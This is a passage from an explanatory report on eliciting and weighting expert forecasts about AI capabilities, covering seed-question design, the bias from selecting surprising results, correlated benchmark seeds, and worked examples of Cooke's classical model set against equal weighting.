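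One solution is to ask about results that hardly anyone has seen. Colson and Cooke suggest unpublished data, or breakdowns of existing data that nobody has calculated before. AI companies have plenty of both. An organiser could use the records of an old test to work out how often the model succeeded on tasks that take a human more than four hours. Even people who remember the overall score would have to think about how the model's success depends on task length.

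Some respondents may still have access to the answers. The people who ran the test may know the result, and their colleagues may have heard it from them. Respondents could also search internal documents or ask an AI model to do so. Hanea and Nane advise having a facilitator present, at least by video call, whenever people answer seed questions about past results remotely.

A company could instead ask researchers about results from before they joined. This works only if the results stayed inside the company, because new staff will often have read the published ones. People who joined at different times would also answer different questions, so someone may score low only because their questions were harder. Organisers can adjust for difficulty by comparing each answer with other people's answers to the same question, but only if several people answer it.

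Forecasts that people recorded at the time avoid hindsight. A company that asks its staff to predict test scores before each release will soon have a useful archive. The answers need to be more precise than the broad options in Anthropic's Opus 4.6 survey, which would reveal little about anyone's accuracy. Each forecast also needs an exact date, because people who answer later may have seen newer results, as some did in the AI Digest survey. An archive can only help in judging people who made forecasts.

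The remaining option is to ask about results that do not exist yet. *ForecastBench*, by Karger and colleagues, tests how well AI systems forecast using only questions about future events, because no system can have seen the answers. In a case study, Hemming and colleagues asked experts 13 questions about the Great Barrier Reef, such as how much coral bleaching the next survey of a particular reef would find, and scored the answers when the monitoring data came in.

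Colson and Cooke describe a study of the Great Lakes in which nine experts answered 13 seed questions about fishing, wildlife watching and the cost of using lake water in 2006. Government agencies later published the true figures. The target questions included what those figures would have been if ships had never brought invasive species into the lakes. That can't be observed, and neither can how fast an AI company would have worked without AI. But the experts' answers to the seed questions could still show which of them understood the quantities involved.

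An AI company could ask respondents what the next checkpoint (a saved version of a model in training) will score on a held-out test, whose questions the developers have kept out of the training data. Public tests are less suitable because models may have trained on them, so respondents would have to guess how much of the test had leaked as well as how capable the model was. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites research in which GPT-4 correctly guessed missing answer options on MMLU, a public test, 57% of the time, which suggests that it may have seen the test.

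Respondents would answer the seeds and the target question on the same day. The company would then run the test and calculate the weights before making its decision. People who train the model may have seen early results, or may be able to change the outcome, so a separate team should choose and run the test. Forward-looking seeds are the best choice if the timetable allows, with unpublished results used if there are too few.

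### Why a set of surprises rewards recklessness

Another advantage of forward-looking seeds is that nobody can pick them for having surprised people. Organisers who choose from past results can easily pick them for that reason, because people remember surprises.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance to each of 50 events, and 10 of them happen. She is perfectly calibrated. Her colleague gives every event a 90% chance. Their Brier scores on all 50 events are

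forecaster: (10 × 0.8² + 40 × 0.2²) / 50 = 0.16

colleague: (10 × 0.1² + 40 × 0.9²) / 50 = 0.65.

An organiser who asks only about the 10 events that happened will score the forecaster at 0.8² = 0.64 and her colleague at 0.1² = 0.01. The colleague looks almost perfect, and a weighting rule would give him most of the influence over the target question.

The same thing happens with numerical estimates. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) simulated 10,000 results with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. One forecaster made the best possible use of the available information, and another added 2.5 to each of the first forecaster's estimates. Across all results, the average squared error was 0.67 for the first and 6.96 for the second. On the highest 5% of results alone, it was 2.12 for the first and 1.61 for the second, so the badly biased forecaster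 appeared better.

In *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang argue that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement. Their evidence comes from two laboratory experiments and the Wall Street Journal's survey of economic forecasters. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains that people who overreact to what they see make more extreme predictions, so they are more likely to be right when something extreme happens.

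People who predicted rapid AI progress were not necessarily reckless, and some may have understood AI better than their colleagues did. Judging whether they did requires their full records, including the times they expected a jump that never came.

Organisers should therefore list everything that people forecast and draw the seeds from it at random. Balancing surprises against other results is not enough. If half of the seeds are events that happened and half are events that did not, the calibrated forecaster scores (0.64 + 0.04) / 2 = 0.34, and her colleague scores (0.01 + 0.81) / 2 = 0.41. She scores better than he does, but both do worse than someone who answers 50% every time and scores 0.25. Her 20% forecasts look too low because the organiser has raised the share of events that happened from a fifth to a half.

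If the organiser still wants plenty of surprises, weighting the questions can correct the distortion. If the set has five of the 10 events that happened and five of the 40 that did not, each of the first five should count twice and each of the other five eight times. The forecaster's score then returns to 0.16. But the result depends heavily on a few questions, so a larger random sample is better.

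Including surprisingly low results as well as surprisingly high ones stops favouring people who always guess high, but it favours people who give very wide ranges, because every answer lies far from what most people expected. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) shows that grouping forecasts by what happened biases the evaluation even when it looks harmless. Lerch and colleagues recommend grouping by what people forecast instead. For example, an organiser could use every event to which an earlier panel gave a probability between 10% and 30%, whether or not it happened.

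### Twelve benchmarks may carry the evidence of three

AI models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single underlying factor accounted for 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two earlier studies in which the average correlation between tests was 0.56 in one and 0.73 in the other.

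*The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) expresses this as a number of effective dimensions, which would be 12 for twelve unrelated tests and one for twelve tests that ranked and spaced every model identically. For the most advanced models, the number was between 2.86 and 4.80 in every set of benchmarks examined, including a set of 12.

These studies compare scores across models, but for seed questions it matters more whether a respondent's errors are correlated. They often will be, because someone who expects too little from the next model will probably guess too low on its coding, mathematics and science tests. The four AI results that forecasters missed together in the 2022 tournament are an example.

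If every pair of a person's errors has the same correlation *ρ*, the average of *n* errors is as informative as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With 12 seeds and a correlation of 0.27, that is 12 / 3.97, or about three. Doubling the number of seeds to 24 raises it only to 3.3, and no number of similar seeds can raise it above 1/0.27, or 3.7.

Treating related seed questions as independent makes luck look like skill. Suppose two researchers are equally skilled, but one always guesses a little high and the other a little low. If AI progress over the next six months is unexpectedly fast, the first will be closer on nearly every seed. With 12 unrelated seeds, the chance that this researcher would be closer on all of them by luck is one in 4,096. If all 12 results depend on the same overall pace of progress, the chance could be as high as one in two. Cooke's scoring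 method treats the seeds as independent, so it would count one lucky guess about that pace as 12 separate successes.

Organisers can reduce the problem by choosing seeds that cover different abilities and periods, including some periods of slow progress, and by using practical trials as well as tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found almost no correlation (0.04) between HumanEval, a coding test, and MMLU-Pro, a test of difficult academic knowledge. That figure may rest on as few as five models, so it is only a hint about which tests to combine. *BenchScope* (2026) cites research in which models trained to reason better also produced more harmful output. The outcome of a seed about harmful output could therefore move in the opposite direction to the others.

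If several seed questions still depend on the same checkpoint, a company can average each person's errors on them and treat the result as one seed. This leaves fewer seeds but makes the company less likely to overstate the evidence.

### From predicting scores to judging research ability

A researcher who is good at predicting test scores may not be good at judging whether a model can do a job. There is evidence that forecasting skill carries over only partly from one kind of question to another.

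Atanasov and Himmelstein report that in Philip Tetlock's 2005 study of political experts, the correlation between experts' calibration inside and outside their specialities was 0.39, and between their calibration on short-term and long-term questions it was 0.53. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.39 means that the better of two people on one set of questions has about a 63% chance of being better on the other set, and a correlation of 0.53 means about a 68% chance. Both are usefully better than a coin toss, but the person with the worse record would still be better about a third of the time. The advantage would be smaller on a single target question, where luck matters more.

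*The Forecasting Proficiency Test* offers stronger evidence for a general skill. It describes a one-hour test whose scores explain 75% of the variation in how accurately people forecast a wide variety of events. The test includes forecasting questions and also measures abilities such as reasoning from base rates (how often something usually happens). If a general skill matters this much, a company could learn something about its researchers' forecasting ability from questions unrelated to AI.

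Hanea and Nane cite two studies in which experts who gave better quantiles for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on one another, even though both tasks covered the same subject. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* makes a similar point about AI. Someone may be well calibrated about whether a model will score above 90% on a named test but poorly calibrated about when AI will match general human intelligence.

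Another reason for caution is that the developers in METR's study ranked tasks by length fairly well but misjudged how AI affected their speed. Similarly, the 2022 superforecasters beat the experts on climate technology but not on AI.

None of the correlations compares people's accuracy about test scores with their accuracy about a model's ability to do research. So the case for expecting accuracy to transfer is strongest when the seed questions involve the same kind of judgement as the target question. Unlike a question about a multiple-choice test, a question about how much of a week-long project a model will complete requires respondents to think about vague instructions, unnoticed mistakes and the standards of whoever checks the work.

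A company could check for transfer by scoring its researchers' forecasts about test scores separately from their forecasts about practical work, but a small group would give too imprecise an estimate. If the correlation between the two sets of forecasting scores were 0.4 among 18 people, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.1 to 0.7. The company would need to combine results from several rounds or pool them with other companies' results.

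Transfer also affects whether anyone accepts the weights. Colson and Cooke warn that reviewers will reject the weights if they don't believe the seed questions measure the relevant ability. Hanea and Nane recommend publishing all the questions, which would let outsiders judge how closely the seed questions resemble the target questions. A company may have to keep some internal results private, but it could show them to an outside reviewer.

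### An illustrative bank

The table below gives ten possible seeds for an AI company. Each asks for 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles.

| Type | Seed question | Source of the answer | Main weakness | Target it informs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | What will the next checkpoint score on a held-out set of research tasks? | The company's own test, after everyone has answered | Staff who train the model may have seen early results | Can the model do well-defined research tasks? |
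| Benchmark score | What share of the tasks that the last model failed does the new one pass? | An unpublished rerun of an internal test | People who ran the test know the answer | How much does each new model add? |
| Benchmark score | What will the best FrontierMath score be at the end of 2025? | Epoch AI: 40.7% | Well known, so only forecasts archived at the time count | How fast is AI improving at problems with checkable answers? |
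| Task length | What time horizon, at 80% success, will METR report for the next model? | METR's evaluation | The model may be too capable for METR's tasks to measure | How long can a model work unaided? |
| Measured uplift | By what percentage will AI change working time on 100 internal tasks? | A company trial that allows AI at random | Staff may hold back tasks they do not want to do by hand | How much faster does AI make researchers? |
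| Measured uplift | What share of beginners using language models will complete three core laboratory tasks? | Hong and colleagues: 5.2% | Published result for mid-2025 models, so only archived forecasts count | Does a model give beginners practical skill in biology? |
| Time to saturation | How many months passed before a model scored 90% on a retired internal test? | The company's dated test records | Long-serving staff may remember | How soon will models outgrow the current tests? |
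| Failed prediction | What will the best SWE-bench Verified score be in mid-2025? (*AI 2027* predicted 85%) | Lifland and Kokotajlo: 74.5% | Well known, so only archived forecasts count | When will an expected jump fail to arrive? |
| Past plan | What share of its goals did an earlier three-month scaffolding project meet? | Planning documents and final test results | Project members remember, and some goals are vague | What could three months of scaffolding add to a model? |
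| Practical work | What percentage of the steps in ten week-long junior projects will the model complete? | Reviewers who do not know whether a person or a model did the work | Expensive, and reviewers may disagree | Can the model do an entry-level researcher's job? |

The last seed is the closest to the question that Anthropic asked its staff, and it takes the most effort to answer. The benchmark seeds take little effort, but several of them may depend on the same advance. Time to saturation has the advantage of covering a longer period. On MMLU, a well-known example, GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. Internal tests that the company has retired would work better because fewer people know their history.

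Three of the ten questions have published answers, so organisers can use them to score only people who made a forecast at the time. That leaves seven for everyone else, which is fewer than is usually recommended. A working bank would need several questions of each type, and the organisers would draw from it at random instead of picking the most striking results. They would also have to keep adding questions, because a seed question tests only memory once respondents have learned the answer.

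## Scoring researchers and weighting them: Cooke's classical model

Once researchers have answered the seed questions and the true values are known, the organisers need a rule for turning each person's record into a weight. The best-known rule for quantile answers is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke and two colleagues first proposed in 1988. More than 100 expert panels have used it, on subjects from volcanoes to investment banking. The name refers to classical statistics, because the model tests each expert's answers much as a statistician tests a hypothesis.

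Each expert gets a calibration score, which measures how well the true values fall where the expert's quantiles imply they should, and an information score, which measures how narrow the expert's ranges are. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score falls below a minimum.

### The calibration score

Each researcher gives 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for every seed and target question. These quantiles divide the possible answers into four intervals. For a well-calibrated researcher, the expected shares of true values in these intervals are *p* = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05).

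The organisers then count where the true values of the seeds fell. Suppose that two researchers, A and B, answered the same ten seeds:

| Where the true value fell | Expected share | Researcher A | Researcher B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5% quantile | 5% | 1 | 0 |
| Between the 5% and 50% quantiles | 45% | 4 | 2 |
| Between the 50% and 95% quantiles | 45% | 4 | 3 |
| Above the 95% quantile | 5% | 1 | 5 |

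A's observed shares are *s* = (0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.1). B keeps underestimating, and B's shares are (0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5), so half of the true values lie above B's 95% quantile.

The model measures the gap between observed and expected shares by the relative information

*I*(*s*, *p*) = Σ *sᵢ* ln(*sᵢ*/*pᵢ*),

where the sum runs over the four intervals and an empty interval adds nothing. It is zero when the shares match exactly, and it grows as they move apart. For the two researchers,

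A: 2 × 0.1 ln(0.1/0.05) + 2 × 0.4 ln(0.4/0.45) ≈ 0.044

B: 0.2 ln(0.2/0.45) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.45) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.05) ≈ 0.867.

A gap of a given size is stronger evidence of poor calibration when it comes from more seeds, so the model multiplies the gap by 2*N*, where *N* is the number of seeds. The resulting test statistic, 2*N*·*I*(*s*, *p*), is about 0.89 for A and 17.35 for B.

With many independent seeds, a well-calibrated person's statistic follows a chi-square distribution, which has three degrees of freedom here because any three of the shares determine the fourth. The calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated person would get a statistic at least as large as the one observed. It is about 0.83 for A and 0.0006 for B.

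One answer can change the score a lot. If one of the five values that B missed had fallen just inside the range, B's score would have been 0.006, ten times higher. If one more true value had landed above A's 95% quantile instead of just below it, A's score would have dropped from 0.83 to 0.31. The size of a miss makes no difference, so a researcher who misses by one percentage point loses as much as one who misses by 50.

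Small differences between good scores therefore mean little. A's 0.83 is the highest score possible with ten seeds, because a perfect match would need half a seed in each outer interval. Hanea and Nane describe two imaginary experts who give the same 90% ranges for ten seeds. The first scores 0.83. The second, whose medians are exactly right on four seeds, scores only 0.39, because the model counts a value equal to the median as below it. Hanea and Nane also show that the chi-square curve fits poorly with only ten seeds. They suggest treating any score above about 0.05 as good and using the scores only for rough distinctions.

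Ten seeds are also too few to reliably identify people whose ranges are too wide. Someone whose ranges contain all ten true values, with five above their medians and five below, still scores 0.55.

### The information score

The information score makes up for this by rewarding narrow ranges, which the organisers compare with a background range. For each question, they take the smallest interval that contains every researcher's quantiles and, for a seed, the true value, then extend it by 10% of its length at each end. For a percentage, they can use 0 to 100 instead.

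The model assumes that each researcher's probability is spread evenly within each of the four intervals. If *rᵢ* is the share of the background range that interval *i* covers, the information score for one question is

Σ *pᵢ* ln(*pᵢ*/*rᵢ*).

A researcher whose quantiles were 5, 50 and 95 on a scale of 0 to 100 would score zero for information, because those answers add nothing to the background range.

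Suppose the target question is what percentage of the steps in a set of junior research projects a new model will complete unaided. A answers 20%, 40% and 58%, and B answers 8%, 12% and 16%. A's four intervals cover 20%, 20%, 18% and 42% of the scale, so A's information score is

0.05 ln(0.05/0.20) + 0.45 ln(0.45/0.20) + 0.45 ln(0.45/0.18) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.42) ≈ 0.6.

B's score is about 2.0. Suppose that their average scores across the ten seeds are also 0.6 and 2.0.

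An expert with a wide 90% range can score as high as one with a narrow range. Hanea and Nane compare an expert who answers 40, 50 and 60 with one who answers 15, 17 and 75. The second expert's range is three times as wide, but both score about 1.15 because the second puts 45% of the probability between 15 and 17.

A researcher's information score also depends on colleagues' answers. If one researcher gives an extremely high 95% quantile, the background range widens and everyone else's information score rises. Organisers therefore cannot compare information scores between studies. For quantities that might vary by a factor of 10,000 or more, Hanea and Nane advise measuring the range on a logarithmic scale, so that the step from 1 to 10 counts as much as the step from 1,000 to 10,000.

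### From scores to weights

A researcher's weight before scaling is

calibration score × information score, if the calibration score is at least *α*, and 0 otherwise,

where *α* is the cut-off. The organisers then divide each weight by the total so that the weights add up to 1. With a cut-off low enough to keep both researchers, A gets 0.83 × 0.6 ≈ 0.50 and B gets 0.0006 × 2.0 = 0.0012. A's share is 99.8%.

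B's narrow ranges hardly help, because B would need an information score of about 830 to match A's weight, and the scores of 322 experts in past studies ran from 0.25 to 3.81. Cooke chose the two measures so that calibration would dominate the weight. Within a panel, information scores typically differ by a factor of less than three, while calibration scores differ by factors of thousands or more.

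Information matters more when several people are reasonably well calibrated. TU Delft's *The information score of the DM*, a page from an online course, gives an example with three experts ("DM" stands for "decision maker", the model's name for a combined distribution):

| Expert | Calibration score | Information score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00004 | 1.418 | 0.007% |
| B | 0.608 | 0.558 | 43% |
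| C | 0.327 | 1.354 | 57% |

Expert C's calibration score is about half of expert B's, but C gets more weight because C's ranges are much more informative. Expert A gets almost no weight, even though A's ranges are the most informative.

The cut-off is there to encourage honesty. With a suitable cut-off, experts who answer many seeds get their highest expected score only by stating what they really believe. The theory does not give a value for the cut-off, and Cooke describes three ways to choose one:

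- An inclusive cut-off is low enough to give everyone some weight.
- A statistical threshold, usually 0.05 or 0.01, removes people with poor calibration scores.
- An optimised cut-off is the one that makes the combined distribution score best on the seeds.

To find the optimised cut-off, the organisers try each researcher's calibration score in turn. For each one, they combine the answers of everyone who scored at least that well, then calculate the combination's calibration and information scores on the seeds, as they would for a single expert. They choose the cut-off that gives the highest product of these two scores.

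A computer could instead search for the weights that give the combination the best score. Cooke rejects this because those weights generally don't reflect how well each expert did, and because experts might distort their answers to influence the result. The risk of manipulation is also a reason to choose the method for setting the cut-off before anyone sees the scores, since a company that tried all three methods could pick the one that gave the answer it preferred.

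### The pooled estimate

Cooke's model averages the researchers' probabilities rather than their quantiles. For any value *x*, the pooled probability that the true answer is at or below *x* is the weighted average of the probabilities the researchers give. A gives a 5% chance that the new model will complete less than 20% of the steps, and B gives about 95%. The pooled probability is 0.998 × 5% + 0.002 × 95%, or about 5.2%.

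Repeating this for every value gives a full distribution, from which the organisers can read new quantiles. The table compares the result with two simpler combinations:

| Estimate | 5% quantile | 50% quantile | 95% quantile | Chance of completing more than half the steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher A | 20% | 40% | 58% | 25% |
| Researcher B | 8% | 12% | 16% | 3% |
| Pooled with performance weights | 19% | 40% | 58% | 25% |
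| Pooled with equal weights | 8% | 19% | 57% | 14% |
| Average of the quantiles | 14% | 26% | 37% | 4% |

Performance weighting returns A's answer almost unchanged. Equal weighting produces a distribution with one cluster of probability around 12% and another around 40%. Its median, 19%, falls between them, where neither researcher expects the answer to be, so a company using equal weights here should report the whole distribution.

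### Why not average the quantiles

The last row of the table shows the result of averaging the two researchers' 5% quantiles, their medians and their 95% quantiles. The resulting range of 14% to 37% contains neither researcher's median. It is supposed to have a 90% chance of containing the true answer, but A gives it only a 40% chance and B gives it 24%.

The width of the averaged range is the average of the two researchers' widths, so it would be the same 23 points if B had centred on 80% instead of 12%. Disagreement between researchers is evidence that the answer is uncertain, and averaging the quantiles discards that evidence.

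This could change a decision. Suppose the company takes a precaution when the chance that the model will complete over half the steps exceeds the earlier 4.8% boundary. It would take the precaution if it used either pooled distribution, but not if it used the averaged quantiles, which imply only a 4% chance.

However, Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, show that both methods give the same mean and that averaging quantiles always gives a narrower distribution. The narrower distribution would help if averaging probabilities made the combined range too wide, as it can when each person's range is already wide enough.

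Most experts have the opposite problem. *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* (Cooke, 2022) compared the methods on 49 studies in which only 26% of the experts had calibration scores above 0.05. Averaging the experts' quantiles gave a score below 0.05 in 28 of the studies, compared with two for pooling their distributions with equal weights and three for pooling them with performance weights.

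The choice matters even to a company that wants only a best guess. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) found that the median of the performance-weighted distribution reduced prediction error by 58% compared with a plain average of the experts' medians. Applying the weights directly to the medians reduced it by 43%.

### How weight ends up on one or two people

Performance weights often leave most of a panel with no direct influence. Optimised weighting gave one expert all the weight in 15 of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke reviewed, or in 13 if the weights could vary by question.

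One reason is that good calibration scores are rare. Only 87 of the roughly 320 experts scored above 0.05, and about a third scored below 0.0001. In the Great Lakes study of invasive species, the nine experts' scores ranged from less than two billionths to 0.45. Two experts received weights of 65% and 35%, and the other seven received zero weight. The combined medians were still similar to those from equal weighting, but equal weighting gave 90% ranges that were 34% wider on average.

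Weight can also go to a single expert when many score well. *Supplementary Online Material Structured Expert Judgment for Asian Carp with Out-of-Sample Validation* reports on 11 experts who assessed how an invasive fish might affect Lake Erie. Nine had calibration scores above 0.05, but the optimised cut-off gave all the weight to the one with the highest, 0.76. The next two scored 0.67 and 0.62. Two experts had a slightly higher product of calibration and information than the chosen one, but they got no weight because the cut-off applies only to calibration.

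A difference between 0.76 and 0.67 is far too small to show that one expert is better than another. In the carp study, the top expert's score would have fallen from 0.76 to 0.66 if the analysts had treated everyone as having answered 15 seeds instead of 11. They used 11 because one expert had answered only that many, and people who answer fewer seeds tend to get higher scores because there is less evidence against them.

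Giving all the weight to one person can still be reasonable, because adding others may only widen the combined distribution without making it more accurate. But if that researcher has a blind spot or has misread the target question, nobody else's answer will dilute the mistake. The organisers can check how fragile the result is by removing one researcher or one seed at a time and recalculating. In the carp study, removing the top expert changed the combined estimates by less than the experts typically differed from one another, and the new combination still scored well.

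People with zero weight can still affect the result, because everyone's quantiles help set the background range. In a study of melting ice sheets that Hanea and Nane describe, removing one expert whose weight was already zero lowered the combination's calibration score from 0.7 to 0.3. Zero-weight researchers may also have explained evidence that their colleagues lacked, so the organisers should keep their written reasons.

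The more serious problem is a panel in which nobody is well calibrated. In about a fifth of Colson and Cooke's studies, no expert had a calibration score above 0.05. If most researchers score around 0.000001 and one scores 0.0001, that one may get nearly all the weight despite being badly calibrated. Hanea and Nane think equal weights are a much better choice in such cases. AI companies could easily face this problem, because forecasters have so often shared the same error of underestimating AI test scores.

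### When seeds depend on one another

The calibration test treats the seeds as independent, so one surprise can count as several mistakes. If all ten seeds concern the next model's test scores, and the model turns out far better than anyone had reason to expect, B's five misses might all come from that one surprise.

Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, simulated perfectly calibrated experts to measure how dependence between seed variables affects their scores. With ten independent seeds, 2.9% of the experts scored below 0.05, rather than the expected 5%, because the chi-square curve is only approximate for so few seeds. With the strongest dependence tested, 14.3% scored below 0.05.

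Adding more seeds with the same dependence made the problem worse. With 100 seeds, 68% of perfectly calibrated experts scored below 0.05.

Calleo's simplest correction divides the test statistic by a "design effect", a measure of how much dependence inflates the statistic on average. For the ten most dependent seeds it was about 1.62, so they carried as much information as 10/1.62, or about six, independent ones. Applying that figure to researchers A and B gives

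A: 0.89/1.62 ≈ 0.55, for a calibration score of 0.91

B: 17.35/1.62 ≈ 10.7, for a calibration score of 0.013.

B's score is now more than 20 times as high as before, and A's share of the weight falls from 99.8% to 95%. The two researchers stay in the same order, as would the members of any group who all have the same design effect, but the weights can change a great deal.

Less information is lost here than when averaging a person's errors, because sorting true values into four intervals hides some of the dependence between seeds. If every pair of seeds has a correlation of 0.25, then according to Calleo, no number of seeds can provide more information than about 15 independent ones, compared with four for averaged errors.

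The design effect is harder to estimate than to apply. When true values keep landing above someone's medians, the person may be biased or the seeds may share an unexpected cause, and one set of results cannot fully separate the two explanations. Calleo's method estimates dependence from the pattern among related seeds and ignores any overall shift, to avoid treating a researcher's bias as dependence. In three studies with well-documented seeds, it estimated that 18 to 21 seeds were equivalent to 11 to 13 independent ones, although conclusions about individual experts depended on how Calleo modelled the dependence.

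Excalibur, the standard software for the classical model, already has a setting that reduces the effective number of seeds in the same way. Hanea and Nane advise using it only to compare studies with different numbers of seeds. Calleo's results give another reason to use it, provided the organisers estimate the dependence instead of choosing a value that gives the weights they want. In 45 published studies, assuming design effects between 1.25 and 2 moved more than 5% of the optimised weight in 29% to 44% of cases. An AI company could calculate its weights with design effects of 1, 1.5 and 2 and see whether its decision changes.

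### Variants of the weights

The weights so far are "global", so a researcher's weight is the same on every question. The model also allows item-specific weights, which multiply the calibration score by the researcher's information score on each question instead of their average over the seed questions. A researcher who knows little about one question can then give a wide range and lose influence on that question only.

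In the TU Delft example, expert C has a global weight of 57%. If C gave such wide ranges on one target that C's information score there fell to 0.3, while B's stayed at 0.558, C's weight on that target would fall to about 22%. Such item-specific weights could suit an AI company whose researchers know different fields, because an engineer could have more influence on a question about coding and less on one about biology. They work only if people recognise what they do not know, since someone who is confidently wrong about an unfamiliar field will give a narrow range and gain weight. Cooke mentions anecdotal evidence that item-specific weights do better when experts have had more training in giving probabilities.

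Another option is to remove everyone below a fixed cut-off, such as 0.05, and weight the rest equally. This fits the advice not to read much into differences between good scores. In the carp study, nine experts would each have had one ninth of the weight instead of one expert having all of it. The drawback is that narrower ranges no longer increase a researcher's weight, so a cautious researcher whose ranges are far too wide can pass the cut-off and count as much as an equally well-calibrated colleague who is much more informative.

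This rule would give researcher A all the weight and researcher B none, so in a group of two it hardly differs from the full model. It makes more difference in a larger group with several good scorers.

### Yes-or-no questions

Many questions about AI models have yes-or-no answers, such as whether a model will pass a given test. Forecasts for these questions have no quantiles to check, so the calibration score does not apply in the form above.

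Cooke devised a version for such questions that sorts predictions into bins. Events that a researcher gave a probability between 10% and 20% go into one bin, those given 20% to 30% go into the next, and so on. The organisers then compare how often the events in each bin happened with the probabilities the researcher gave. With 40 questions and ten bins, the average bin contains only four events, too few to show much. Hanea and Nane say that this version needs many more seeds than the one for quantiles, that few studies have used it, and that Excalibur does not include it.

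The usual substitute is to base the weights on each person's average Brier score. The organisers still have to choose a formula. Suppose that one researcher averages 0.16 over 40 seeds and another averages 0.20. Two simple formulas give different weights:

- If weights are proportional to 1 divided by the Brier score, the researchers get 56% and 44%.
- If weights are proportional to how far each score is below 0.25, the score for always answering 50%, they get 64% and 36%. Anyone who scores 0.25 or worse gets nothing.

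If the first researcher gives a target event a 30% chance and the second gives it 10%, the pooled probability is 21% with the first formula and 23% with the second. Both formulas weight the researchers far more evenly than the classical model does, because Brier scores do not differ by factors of thousands.

The first formula can reward reckless answers when there are few seed questions. Someone who answers 0% to a single question and is right has a Brier score of zero and would get all the weight. The second formula limits how much anyone can gain from a lucky extreme answer, so it is safer when there are few questions.

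Brier scores can also be used to select people instead of weighting them. Hanea, Burgman and colleagues did this in a four-year tournament on world events, described in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*. From the third year, they put the previous year's best scorers into one group without telling them. That group did better than the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the one year with enough data, they also weighted the group's members by Cooke's method for yes-or-no questions, which produced a further small gain that was also not significant. Their Brier scores run from 0 to 2 because they add up the errors for both "yes" and "no", so halving them makes them comparable with the scores used here.

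Cooke objects to using Brier scores as weights because they can favour a badly calibrated forecaster over a perfectly calibrated one. Suppose two forecasters each give a 40% chance of rain on 500 days and a 60% chance on another 500. For the first forecaster, it rains on 40% of the 40% days and 60% of the 60% days, so the forecasts are perfectly calibrated and the Brier score is 0.24. For the second, it never rains on the 40% days and always rains on the 60% days, so the forecasts are badly calibrated, but the Brier score is lower, and therefore better, at 0.16.

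The objection is right about calibration, but the second forecaster can tell wet days from dry ones, which is valuable because someone who knew the pattern could correct the probabilities and forecast perfectly. Brier scores reward both calibration and the ability to tell events apart, so organisers who need to use a researcher's probabilities without correcting them should check calibration separately.

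Hanea and Nane advise against mixing quantile questions and yes-or-no questions in one application of the classical model. A company with a yes-or-no target therefore needs many yes-or-no seeds, unless it restates the target as a quantity. For example, "Can the model do a junior researcher's job?" could become "What percentage of the steps in these projects will the model complete?" Ten to 15 quantile seeds would then be enough for a rough set of weights, though the company would still have to decide what percentage counts as doing the job.

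## Does performance weighting beat equal weighting?

Performance weighting takes more work than equal weighting, so it is only worth using if it gives better estimates. It did in most studies comparing the two, but the gain was much smaller on new questions than on the ones used to set the weights, and it came from narrower ranges, not better calibration. Cooke himself wrote or co-wrote much of the evidence.

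### The Delft database

Most of the evidence comes from one collection. *TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) describes 45 panels, whose 521 experts gave more than 67,000 probability distributions. The largest group of experts assessed volcanoes and dams, and the next largest assessed nuclear safety. Others worked on water pollution, aviation, disease and banking. Clients commissioned the studies and approved the results, so the experts were answering practical questions from their own fields.

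Later studies brought the total to 78. *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments* (Hemming, Hanea and colleagues, 2020) reports that performance weighting scored better than equal weighting in 76 of them. These were in-sample results, meaning the analysts tested each combination on the same seed questions they had used to set its weights.

In-sample tests favour weighting because they reward luck. If ten equally well-calibrated researchers answer many seeds, chance alone spreads their calibration scores evenly between 0 and 1, so the highest of the ten scores is 0.91 on average. On new seeds, that researcher's expected score is 0.5, the same as everyone else's. The optimised cut-off adds to the problem because it selects whichever group of experts did best on the original seeds.

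If performance weights did no better than equal weighting even on the questions used to set them, there would be no reason to expect them to do better on other questions.

### Clemen's challenge and Cooke's reply

An out-of-sample test checks the weights on questions that weren't used to set them. The ideal test would use the target questions, but their answers rarely become known. Analysts therefore hold back some seed questions, set the weights using the rest, and test the weighted combination on the ones they held back.

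Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, removed one seed at a time, recalculated the weights and used them to predict the missing seed. Performance weighting did better in nine of 14 studies. If the two methods were equally good, it would do better in at least nine about 21% of the time. Clemen compared equal weighting to an index fund, which stock-market experts never seem able to beat.

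In *Response to discussants*, Cooke (2008) checked half of Clemen's figures and found them correct, but argued that removing one seed question at a time is unfair to performance weighting. Removing a question raises the weight of people who answered it badly, because their mistake no longer counts against them. The test then scores the reweighted combination on that same question.

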